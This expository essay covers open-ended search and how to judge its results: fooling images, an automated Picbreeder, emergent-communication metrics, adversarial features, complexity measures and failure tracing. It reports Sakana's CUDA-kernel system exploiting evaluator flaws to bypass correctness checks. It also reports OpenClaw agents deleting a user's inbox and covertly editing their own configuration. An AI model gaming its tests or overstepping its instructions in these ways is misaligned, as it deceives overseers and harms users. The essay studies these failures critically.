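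The same type of search also produced pictures that people could recognise, including a strawberry, a bagel and a digital clock. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how the researchers entered some of them in the University of Wyoming's juried student exhibition, and the museum accepted and displayed them. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) compares these pictures with the same team's unrecognisable images, which also had very high confidence scores. The score therefore did not distinguish recognisable pictures from meaningless ones.

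One possible repair is to add the fooling images to the training data under their own label. This failed for handwritten digits, where evolution could still find new images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. It seemed to work for photographs, where the median confidence fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable images that people had bred on Picbreeder in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the image generator's style, so as a judge it would have rejected many of the pictures the search was supposed to find.

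### Picbreeder without people

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), replacing its users with vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. In each session, a model started from random images or picked one from a sample of 100 in the shared archive. It then bred images as Picbreeder's users had, and after 20 generations it published one with a title. The researchers ran each setting for 2,000 sessions and repeated this with six random seeds. The models had no overall score to maximise, but the researchers asked them for images that "resemble familiar real-world objects".

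In the default setting, the archives filled with dozens of minor variations on a few forms. To get more variety, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 personality traits and gave each session one at random. The traits include searching for a visual representation of jealousy and liking bad television reception.

The researchers measured the variety of an archive's subject matter by its semantic coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that played the users, wrote a one-sentence caption for every image. A second model converted each caption into a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers then picked 100 widely separated captions $c_1,\dots,c_{100}$ and calculated

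$$r=\max_x\ \min_{1\le i\le 100} d(x,c_i),$$

which is the largest distance from any caption $x$ in the archive to the nearest of the 100. A higher value means that the captions are more spread out.

They used three other measures. Visual coverage is the same calculation applied to the images themselves, using a different model. Semantic recall takes 1,824 names of common objects and measures how well the best image in the archive matches each name. Tree balance measures how evenly the lines of descent branch. The averages in Earle and colleagues were:

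| Who chose the images | Semantic coverage | Visual coverage | Semantic recall | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.692 | 0.612 | 0.080 | 0.540 |
| Default model | 0.696 | 0.614 | 0.087 | 0.235 |
| 100 personalities | 0.710 | 0.659 | 0.089 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.734 | 0.665 | 0.088 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.730 | 0.681 | 0.089 | 0.363 |

The archives made with 1,000 personalities matched the human one on semantic coverage, since the difference of 0.004 is well within the standard error of 0.013. But 10% to 20% of the images in the many-agent archives were uninterpretable patterns, mostly grey and finely detailed. Such patterns were almost absent from the other settings.

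The formula does not check whether a caption accurately describes its image. If the captioning model describes one meaningless pattern as a peacock's tail and another as a circuit board, the archive appears to gain two subjects. But a single strange caption cannot raise the score much, because the researchers built their set of 100 by repeatedly adding the caption farthest from those already chosen. A coverage of 0.734 therefore requires at least 101 captions that are all at least 0.734 apart. An archive of 2,000 images contained between 200 and 400 uninterpretable patterns, which would be enough if their captions varied widely.

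Random choice also produced a lot of visual noise, but its semantic coverage was the lowest in the table. Noise alone does not score well, so the agents must have selected patterns that the captioning model described in unusually varied ways, even though they were not shown the coverage score. Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to fooling images and suspect that successive agents adjusted them until they satisfied several personalities at once. They do not report coverage without these images, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.696 to 0.734 is due to the patterns.

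There is a less dramatic explanation. A person asked to find a picture of jealousy might also settle for a grey swirl, and an agent with a taste for bad television reception is doing what its trait asks when it publishes static. Earle and colleagues acknowledge that some of the traits encouraged noise and that a model playing a role may be keen to find its trait in a meaningless form. In that case the agents were following their instructions, and the mistake was to count the results as a wider range of subjects. (Whether such patterns contain real information that people fail to see is a separate question.)

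### What the other measures detected

None of the other measures in the table gave a clear warning. Semantic recall was 0.088, almost the same as in the human archive. It uses only the best match for each noun, so hundreds of bad images don't lower it as long as the good ones are still there. Visual coverage came from a different model, but it rose along with semantic coverage because strange patterns are also visually spread out. Tree balance depends only on ancestry, and random choice had the highest value.

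Another measure, semantic fidelity, averages how well each image in the archive matches its closest noun. It fell as the researchers added personalities. Earle and colleagues attribute the fall to a desirable change, which is that the agents had stopped filling the archive with copies of a few polished pictures. An archive of 2,000 copies of one good skull would have very high fidelity. But fidelity would also fall if more of the images were meaningless, so a lower value could indicate either more variety or more noise.

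The researchers noticed the patterns by looking at the archives. This was easy with pictures, because a person can take in hundreds at a time. An archive of 2,000 programs would be much harder to check this way.

### Agents that agree on a code

Two trained systems can also agree about inputs that mean nothing to people. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied a game for two neural networks. The sender sees two pictures, one of which is the target, and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver sees the same pictures in random order and has to pick the target, and both networks earn a reward if it does. The pictures always show different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet, so one might expect the symbols to become words for objects.

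In the best run, the agents succeeded 100% of the time on new pictures. They still succeeded 95% of the time when tested on random numbers instead of pictures, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder version of the game, the receiver saw pictures of a different beaver and a different bayonet from the sender's, which should have forced the agents to communicate about the type of object. Agents trained on this version succeeded 83% of the time on new pictures and 87% of the time on random numbers.

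Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured how similar every pair of pictures was in each agent's internal representations, then correlated the two agents' similarities. In successful runs of the first game, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but at only 0.33 with those of the input features. In the sender's representations, two photographs of avocados with similar input features became dissimilar, while a cabin in a field and a telephone became nearly identical. When the researchers swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases. The symbols seemed to express some comparison between the two inputs, perhaps something like "the darker one".

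The agents identified the target, as the game required, but their success does not show that they had words for beavers and bayonets. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argues that the result is unsurprising, because turning low-level details of an image into a code is an easy way to win. It studies a game in which the receiver has to find the target among 128 images, so comparing two pictures is no longer enough. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) objects that agents in such studies usually get their visual features from a fixed, pretrained network. The studies can therefore show how the code relates to those features, but not much about how communication shapes vision itself.

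A measure of communication can be high even when no communication takes place. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, had two agents play simple games in which the rewards for each combination of actions changed at random every round. The agents could exchange messages before acting. One common measure, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

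$$SC=\sum_{a,m}p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

Speaker consistency is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. In the smallest game it was 0.202, and one agent appeared to be announcing its moves. The researchers then trained agents whose messages were always replaced with random ones before delivery. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, although no information could get through.

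The correlation arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to separate situations by which action was best, so the message tended to vary with the action even when the researchers never trained the part of the network that produced messages. When they used separate networks for messages and actions, speaker consistency in the smallest game fell to 0.028.

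Repeating the original experiment would have given the same misleading value, so Lowe and colleagues instead changed the message an agent received and checked whether its choice of action changed. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message made practically no difference. They warn against testing a trained system by cutting off its messages, since a network may fail simply because it has never encountered silence, even if the messages contained nothing useful. The same caution applies to ablation in general. Disabling a part may lower performance only because the rest of the system is now receiving unfamiliar input.

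### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to evolve faster programs for graphics processors. Programmers write these programs, called kernels, in Nvidia's CUDA framework to carry out the basic operations of neural networks. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system translated each of 250 operations from the KernelBench benchmark into CUDA, then repeatedly varied the working kernels and favoured the fastest. An evaluator compared each kernel's output with a reference program's and timed both programs. The system also kept an archive of good kernels to use as examples in later tasks.

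Some of the kernels were fast because a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory let them avoid the correctness check. An outside user on Twitter found the flaw by testing the published kernels. Sakana's team had already looked for such problems. According to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the team had discarded some early results because the system was reusing answers from an earlier run of the reference program. After the Twitter user's discovery, the company apologised, said that the system had also exploited other weaknesses in the benchmark, and promised to revise its results.

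Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, later estimated how much these other weaknesses mattered. They measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times for a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. When they excluded tasks with known flaws, it fell to 1.49 times. The remaining gain is still substantial, but it is less than a quarter of the original improvement over the reference programs.

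Many of the flaws were in the tasks themselves. In one, the final steps turned every result into the same constant, so a kernel that ignored its input was still correct and appeared to be 124 times faster than the reference. In another, multiplication by a diagonal matrix, the reference program was needlessly slow, and Sakana's original announcement had reported a speed-up of about 57 times. Repeating the test would have given a correct answer and a similar speed-up, but the comparison was a poor measure of how well the system could optimise code.

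Other groups found similar problems. *CudaForge* (2025) reports that many of the kernels published for another system, CUDA-L1, contained no CUDA code at all and fell back on the standard library. The researchers found this by reading the kernels, then checked all of their own by hand. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* has since improved the benchmark's tests and added guidance on judging whether a claimed speed-up is plausible. *CUDA Agent* (2026) cites Sakana's experience as a reason for its own precautions.

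Better tests also revealed a milder form of the problem. Lange and colleagues ran some of their improved kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while those for a more complex one kept it. The search had timed each kernel on a single input size, and some of the gains were specific to that size rather than the result of exploiting an error.

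### Using a model to judge what is interesting

Because meaningless variety can satisfy a simple measure of novelty, researchers have tried using trained models to recognise what people would find interesting. In an early example, the Innovation Engine, the researchers who made the fooling images searched for recognisable ones, using a classifier's confidence as a stand-in for human interest. More recent systems ask a language model, on the grounds that it has absorbed human preferences from its training data. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason language models have made it easier to steer open-ended searches towards results that people find meaningful.

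In their original report on the AI CUDA Engineer, Lange and colleagues went further and wrote that this training "ensures" that the models' discoveries match human curiosity. The project's failure was in its correctness test, so it does not disprove the claim. But a sense of what is interesting could not have replaced the missing check, because a kernel that appears to run 100 times faster than expected seems very interesting to anyone who doesn't know the test is flawed.

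The Picbreeder experiment provides some evidence that model judgement helps. Semantic recall was 0.080 with random choice, 0.087 with the default model choosing, and 0.089 with people choosing. The model therefore closed most of the gap between random and human choice, at least as measured by the separate model used to calculate recall. This is impressive, given that a search with an explicit target could not rediscover Picbreeder's Skull or Butterfly.

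A learned judge can share the errors of the system it judges. In the Picbreeder experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the images, rated them and wrote the captions. If it detects some subject in a grey pattern when choosing a parent, it will probably detect one again when writing the caption. Similarly, the sender and receiver in the communication game agreed closely with each other while their representations corresponded less and less to the pictures.

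A more advanced model is not necessarily a better judge either. Earle and colleagues found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro produced worse archives than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with mushroom-like shapes recurring. Smaller models tended towards fine-grained noise.

A second model with different weaknesses is a more promising check, especially if the search never selects on its output. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool GoogLeNet, a second classifier, AlexNet, gave only 21% of them the same label, so it would have flagged most of them as doubtful. But when the researchers selected images by the average confidence of three different networks, evolution still found images that fooled the group with at least 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 classes. If the second model is not used for selection, the search can't adapt to its weaknesses, although two models trained on the same photographs may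 share some.

An unreliable model can still be useful if a more reliable test follows it. Lange and colleagues used language models to screen kernels for three types of error before running them. On small sets with equal numbers of good and bad kernels, the models were right between 73% and 82% of the time, which is too inaccurate for a final verdict. The researchers then ran the kernels that passed on a graphics processor to determine which were correct, so a mistaken approval wasted some time but did not put a faulty kernel in the archive. Pictures have no equivalent test, because whether an image resembles a familiar object depends on what people see in it.

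Earle and colleagues propose having a model caption each suspicious image several times. If the captions differ widely, the image probably has no clear subject. This would catch patterns that the model interprets differently each time, but not those it misreads consistently. AlexNet, for example, would have called the same static a starfish every time. The researchers also suggest asking people to judge the images, which would show whether the coverage scores correspond to anything people can see.

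## Is the line between structure and noise in the artifact or in the observer?

The line is partly in the artifact and partly in the observer. Whether a pattern keeps working when conditions change depends mostly on the artifact and the world, but whether anyone can make sense of it depends on who is looking. Several mathematicians and physicists have tried to measure structure without referring to an observer, but nobody can calculate their measures in general.

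The evidence here comes from mathematics and from neural networks trained on fixed tasks, mostly image classifiers. None of it comes from open-ended systems, but it is relevant to them because anyone judging their output must also separate structure from noise.

### Measures that leave the observer out

If structure is a property of the artifact, a good enough measure would find it whoever applied the measure. The obvious candidate is $K(x)$, the shortest-program measure from the undecidability proof, also known as description length, but it scores random strings highest. It is small for a repetitive string, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the tosses themselves. Fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs are shorter than $n-c$ bits, so fewer than one in $2^c$ strings of length $n$ can be shortened by more than $c$ bits. For $c=10$, that is fewer than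 one in a thousand. An archive of television static would therefore count as more complex than an equally large archive of working programs.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed counting only the regularities, which they called effective complexity. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made the idea precise. They treat a theory of the string $x$ as a probability distribution $Q$ over strings, such as "a million tosses of a fair coin". The theory has a description length $K(Q)$, and its entropy $H(Q)$ is the amount it leaves to chance. A good theory has to satisfy two conditions:

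$$Q(x)\ge 2^{-H(Q)(1+\delta)},\qquad K(Q)+H(Q)\le K(x)+\Delta.$$

The first makes $x$ a typical outcome of the theory, and the second rules out wasteful theories. Both $\delta$ and $\Delta$ are fixed allowances. The effective complexity of $x$ is the length of the shortest good theory. For a million coin tosses, the fair-coin theory qualifies, and stating it takes little more than the 20 or so bits needed to write down the number of tosses.

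Ay and colleagues also proved that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length. But nobody can prove that a particular string has a very high effective complexity. Gregory Chaitin proved that any formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove the size of a particular string's $K(x)$, and effective complexity cannot exceed $K(x)$ by more than $\Delta$. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes.

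Charles Bennett's logical depth measures how many steps a nearly shortest program takes to produce a string, rather than the length of the program. Coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program just prints them. A late row of a cellular automaton is deep if the only way to get it from a short description is to run every step. But calculating depth requires finding a nearly shortest program, and no general procedure can do that. Depth also doesn't measure usefulness, so the result of a long, pointless calculation can be as deep as the result of a useful one.

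AlphaZero's training procedure and the rules of chess are both short, and together with a random seed they are enough to regenerate the trained network. The network therefore has a tiny description length, even though its weights take up megabytes. Finzi and colleagues attribute this odd result to the assumption of unlimited computing power, under which a short program is equivalent to the result of running it for thousands of hours.

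Effective complexity also depends on the observer, because the mathematics leaves open what a theory must explain. Ay and colleagues imagine a scientist who wants a theory to explain why the fine-structure constant, a number in physics, is about 1/137. That scientist will reject any theory that leaves the value to chance, and so will tend to find the universe more complex than a colleague who considers the value an accident.

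### A message with and without its key

An encrypted message is an even harder case for the view that structure belongs to the artifact alone. A reader with the key can recover the original text, but if the cipher is sound, no practical test can distinguish the message from random digits without the key.

The description length is the same for both readers, at most roughly the combined length of the letter, the key and the decryption program. This doesn't help the second reader. Trying every possible 128-bit key, at a billion billion keys per second, would take about ten trillion years.

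On the opposing view, structure exists only relative to an observer's abilities and interests. The key and the computing time are abilities. Interests determine which features matter, as in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, where the observer chooses what to predict. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) draws the same contrast for machine learning. Information is intrinsic to the process that generates the data only if the observer has unlimited computing power and memory, and no real system has either.

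### How much a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of structure for such observers, which they call epiplexity. The observer describes some data $X$ in two parts. The first is a program $P$ that assigns a probability to every possible outcome and runs within a time limit $T$. The second is the extra information needed to say which outcome actually occurred. The best program is the one that makes the total shortest:

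$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that meet the time limit. The epiplexity, $S_T(X)=|P^{*}|$, is the length of the best program. The remainder, $H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^{*}(X)]$, is the part this observer has to treat as random.

Television static has almost no epiplexity, because the short program "every picture is equally likely" describes it as well as any longer program could. A repeating pattern has little epiplexity and little randomness. A secure pseudorandom generator produces encryption-like data by stretching a short key into a long string of $n$ bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer who lacks the key and whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, nearly all $n$ bits count as random and the epiplexity stays close to a small constant.

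Nobody can search through every program, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The rough method adds up how much worse the network predicted each piece of training data when it first met it than it would after training:

$$|P|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the data at step $i$, $P_i$ is the network at that step and $P_M$ is the finished network. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits per symbol to 3 over a million symbols, the estimate is 2.5 million bits. If the data are pure noise, the loss never falls and the estimate is zero. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two mostly rank data sets alike.

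Finzi and colleagues tried this on two-colour cellular automata whose rules have only eight entries each. They trained a language model to predict how a random row of 64 cells would look 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the model soon predicted perfectly, so there was little structure to learn and little remaining randomness. Under rule 30 it made no progress. Under rule 54 it kept improving as training continued, which gave a high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short, so description length would hardly distinguish them.

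A second experiment with rule 54 is better evidence that the observer matters. A model with limited computing power could not work through every step, so it apparently learned about the shapes that travel across the pattern and what happens when they collide. With enough computing power, it became cheaper for a model to apply the rule step by step, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. The data had not changed. (Finzi and colleagues consider this unusual, and expect that for natural data more computing power will generally reveal more structure.)

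Epiplexity still depends on the artifact, however, and once someone has fixed the data and the time limit, its value is not a matter of taste. It does not measure what people can understand, because the observer in these experiments is a neural network. Finzi and colleagues caution that the structure it measures may be irrelevant to any particular task. Epiplexity would also take a lot of compute to use as a search score, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the existing estimates are too computationally demanding to train on directly.

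### Images with the wrong labels

Neural networks can detect patterns that people cannot, and some of these patterns are useful. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are ordinary images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes often add patterns that are useful for recognizing real images of the wrong class, whereas many researchers had treated adversarial examples as faults in the classifier.

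They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary could make:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. Nothing in ordinary training keeps a model from using it, because it lowers the error as well as any other feature.

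To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a wrong class, adjusted the pixels slightly until the classifier chose that class, and made it the photograph's new label. A person looking at the new training set would see dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. They then trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

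| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The last row is the most convincing, even though its figures are the lowest, because that version gives every dog the same wrong label. A classifier that learned what dogs look like would therefore mislabel the dogs in the test, so the new classifier must have learned a good deal from the alterations.

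The random version is weaker evidence because the alterations might have included faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple model on robust features alone and got 23.5% accuracy on the random version but 6.8%, below chance, on the fixed one.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse. They trained a classifier to withstand small alterations, rebuilt the training images to keep only what that classifier used, and trained a new classifier on them in the ordinary way. The new classifier also had some resistance to alterations. This half of the work has held up less well. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), such a classifier was right only 2.0% of the time under a stronger attack, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly to resist.

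The wrong-label experiment suggests that an explanation of a classifier in terms of ears and tails may be easy to follow and still leave out many of the features the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model relies on the omitted features.

### Are the patterns in the photographs or in the network?

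Some adversarial alterations contain nothing useful. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed alterations to fool one classifier while leaving ten similar ones unaffected. These alterations fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary alterations. When Nakkiran repeated the wrong-label experiment with them, the new classifier correctly classified just 2.5% of ordinary photographs, because it had learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the wrong names.

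In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. Their argument required only that some alterations use features that help with ordinary photographs.

Another critic, Eric Wallace, argued that the first classifier had learned from correct labels and was leaking that knowledge into the second. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but point out that the first classifier could pass on useful knowledge only if the alterations carried useful features. That seems right, because a classifier cannot learn to recognise frogs from alterations that have nothing to do with frogs.

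Crawford and colleagues propose separating the two kinds by checking whether an alteration also changes the output of other networks trained in the same way from different random starting points. They also flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered images. Images with ordinary alterations kept their false label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of those with alterations designed not to transfer to other networks went back to their correct label. The researchers suspect a continuous range between the two.

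Even useful patterns may be useful only to some learners. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested four training methods, three of which learn without labels, on images containing only robust or only non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy of ordinary photographs under every method. Non-robust features did well when the network learned from labels, but gave as little as 31% when it learned without them. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They extracted both types of feature from networks trained with labels, so the use of labels in extraction does not by itself explain why only robust features worked well across methods.

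Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and a small change to one can disturb others. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the network was fooled, and training the network to resist attacks changed the superposition. In a full-sized image classifier, they tested only the effect of this training on superposition, so the case that superposition is the main cause there is weaker.

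### Real regularities that can still mislead

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that there is a third possibility besides real patterns and random noise. The patterns may be artefacts in the sense that a lens flare is an artefact of a camera. Such patterns are systematic and reproducible, but they arise from an interaction between the instrument and the world. "Processing artefact" is a clearer term for them, since "artifact" can also mean something a search produces.

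One of Buckner's examples is the overshoot that appears when smooth waves are added up to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly from one level to another. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot locates the jump very well but is a bad guide to the signal's height. In a heartbeat recording, someone could use it to find the phases of the beat, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious mistake.

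On this account, the wrong-label experiment does not settle what the patterns are, because a processing artefact can also be predictive. But a pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many animals have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so a bird's plumage may have real and striking contrasts that people miss.

Buckner also asks why people should trust their own sense of which patterns are real. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. Until that time, every green emerald fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", and Goodman could find no better reason to prefer "green" than that people already use it. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution shaped people to notice features worth tracking. If so, human judgement has a good record on things that mattered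 to our ancestors, but that gives us little reason to trust it about pixels or circuits.

To detect processing artefacts, Buckner recommends studying the same data with many different methods and placing more trust in features that keep appearing. Li and colleagues' comparison of four training methods is in effect such a test, and the non-robust features did badly. This supports Buckner's suspicion, though a pattern that only one method can detect might still be real, as with the plumage. Buckner also concedes that if "artefact" means an unwanted pattern, the same overshoot is an artefact for one purpose and a useful signal for another.

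### Two separate questions

For practical purposes, it helps to ask whether a pattern holds under changed conditions and, separately, whether a person can understand it. The answers can combine in four ways:

| | A person can understand it | Nobody can yet explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds under the changes tested** | The two-parameter bin-packing rule, which works on a wide range of problems | The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which work on new photographs and in other networks |
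| **Fails when conditions change** | "A green background means a frog", which fails for a horse in a field | The alterations of Nakkiran, which rarely fool a newly trained network |

The frog rule comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who use it to show how a moderately accurate classifier might label pictures. The rule is easy to understand, but someone who took that as a sign of quality would trust it too much. Throwing out everything that looked like noise would also lose the predictive features in the top right-hand cell.

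The first question can't be answered until someone specifies which conditions will change. Non-robust features still work when the photograph or network changes, but often fail under a different training method. The tone circuit worked well in one corner of one chip and less well elsewhere. An engineer who will only use that chip at a steady temperature could reasonably put the circuit in the top row. The observer's interests therefore affect which test to run, but not how the artifact performs on it.

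Understanding can also be partial. Buckner cites an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at adversarial images and chose, from a list, the label they thought a computer would give. They did much better than chance. People can therefore sometimes predict the label a classifier will give an image, even when they would never choose that label themselves.

The uninterpretable images in the automated version of Picbreeder could belong in either row of the right-hand column. We can't tell which until someone tests whether models trained in different ways identify the same subjects in them.

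## Why is it hard to trace a failure to its cause?

An engineer who traces a failure usually reproduces it, isolates the part that seems responsible, tests whether that part is the cause, and predicts what a repair will do. Each step is harder when the system keeps changing. A complete record of past versions makes a failure much easier to reproduce, but it often does not show which event caused the failure or whether a repair will work.

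Nobody has shown that any of the main systems described here is open-ended in the strict sense. The digital organisms, evolved programs and self-modifying coding agents all worked towards fixed rewards. The cheating agents were fixed models working on set programming problems and were not part of a search.

### What full logging would solve

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are hard to trace because researchers cannot easily recreate their past states and a small change early in a run can alter everything that follows. They attribute the first problem partly to the lack of an explicit objective and partly to missing information about the system's internal state and the feedback it received.

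A closed program without an objective seems no harder to rerun exactly than one with an objective. Either way, someone needs its code, its starting state and its random seed, the number that determines all its "random" choices. Nobody scored the programs in Tierra, but a run with the same seed should still come out the same. Without an objective, though, somebody has to decide what counts as a failure before they can look for its cause.

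Missing information makes failures harder to trace, and full logging would remove much of this difficulty. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was managing a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and dropped an instruction to ask before acting, and the agent began deleting the inbox. Another OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Logs of the agents' memory and of every change to their files would have made both causes fairly easy to find.

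Many agents also depend on things outside the system, such as websites, users and other companies' language models. An engineer can log their replies and feed them back to the agent to reproduce a run. But if a change to the code makes the agent send a different request, the log will have no reply to that request.

It is hard to trace a failure to its cause because a log records only what happened, and finding the cause means working out what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can change an early condition and run the system again, but Sheth and colleagues point out that the change will have so many knock-on effects that its own contribution is hard to separate. One altered run therefore proves little. Researchers can instead make the same change in many runs and compare how often the failure occurs with and without it, so the difficulty is often the amount of computing required.

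### How digital organisms evolved a complex function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) had nearly everything needed for a diagnosis. They used Avida, a system in which self-copying programs compete for the energy to run. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 types, and copying errors occasionally change, add or remove an instruction.

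The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Its descendants earned extra energy by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The simplest functions doubled their energy supply, while EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree, multiplied it by 32. EQU is the hardest of the nine to build. NAND is the only logic instruction available, and EQU requires at least five NAND operations.

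The researchers ran 50 populations of 3,600 programs each under the same conditions, and 23 of them evolved EQU. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at step 111 of the winning lineage, counting only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. Of these 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 reduced it.

To find which instructions EQU depended on, Lenski and colleagues replaced each of the 60 instructions in the first program that could perform it, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. EQU stopped working when any one of 35 instructions was replaced. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 since the ancestor, and all but one of these were in place before any program performed EQU. A single mutation had completed the function, but an explanation based only on that mutation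 would leave out most of the mechanism.

Just before the EQU function evolved, a mutation that looked like a mistake destroyed the program's ability to perform the NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genome. The mutation might have played no part in producing EQU and survived by luck, because EQU appeared one step later and more than made up for the loss. Lenski and colleagues tested this by reversing the mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, and the program lost that ability. An engineer who reversed the mutation to repair NAND would therefore have removed EQU, the more valuable function.

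Five of the 23 populations had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU appeared, and in three of them EQU depended on that mutation.

Even under these conditions, knockouts missed some of the instructions a program used. One program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the 19 in the shortest program the researchers could write by hand. Its code was partly redundant, so disabling one instruction at a time did not reveal all the instructions involved.

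The rewards had a similar redundancy. When the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 34% of populations, compared with 46% when they rewarded all nine functions. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations. Someone who had withdrawn only one or two rewards at a time could have concluded that the simpler functions hardly mattered.

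Most AI searches are harder to study than Avida. Each organism in Avida had one parent, so its ancestry was a single chain. AlphaEvolve's language model is given a parent program and several others, and it may draw on any of them or on its training data. Lenski and colleagues could also check exactly whether a program performed the logic function EQU, whereas a failure in an AI agent may be a vague tendency that appears only sometimes.

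### Replaying a run from different points

A replay experiment estimates when an outcome became likely. Researchers save the state of a run at several points, restart it many times from each with new random seeds, and count how often the outcome occurs. Unlike a shadow run, which switches selection off, a replay normally keeps everything the same except the random numbers. If $s_g$ of the $n$ replays from generation $g$ produce the outcome, the estimated chance and its standard error are

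$$\hat p_g=\frac{s_g}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)}{n}}.$$

A sharp rise between two neighbouring generations means that something important happened in between.

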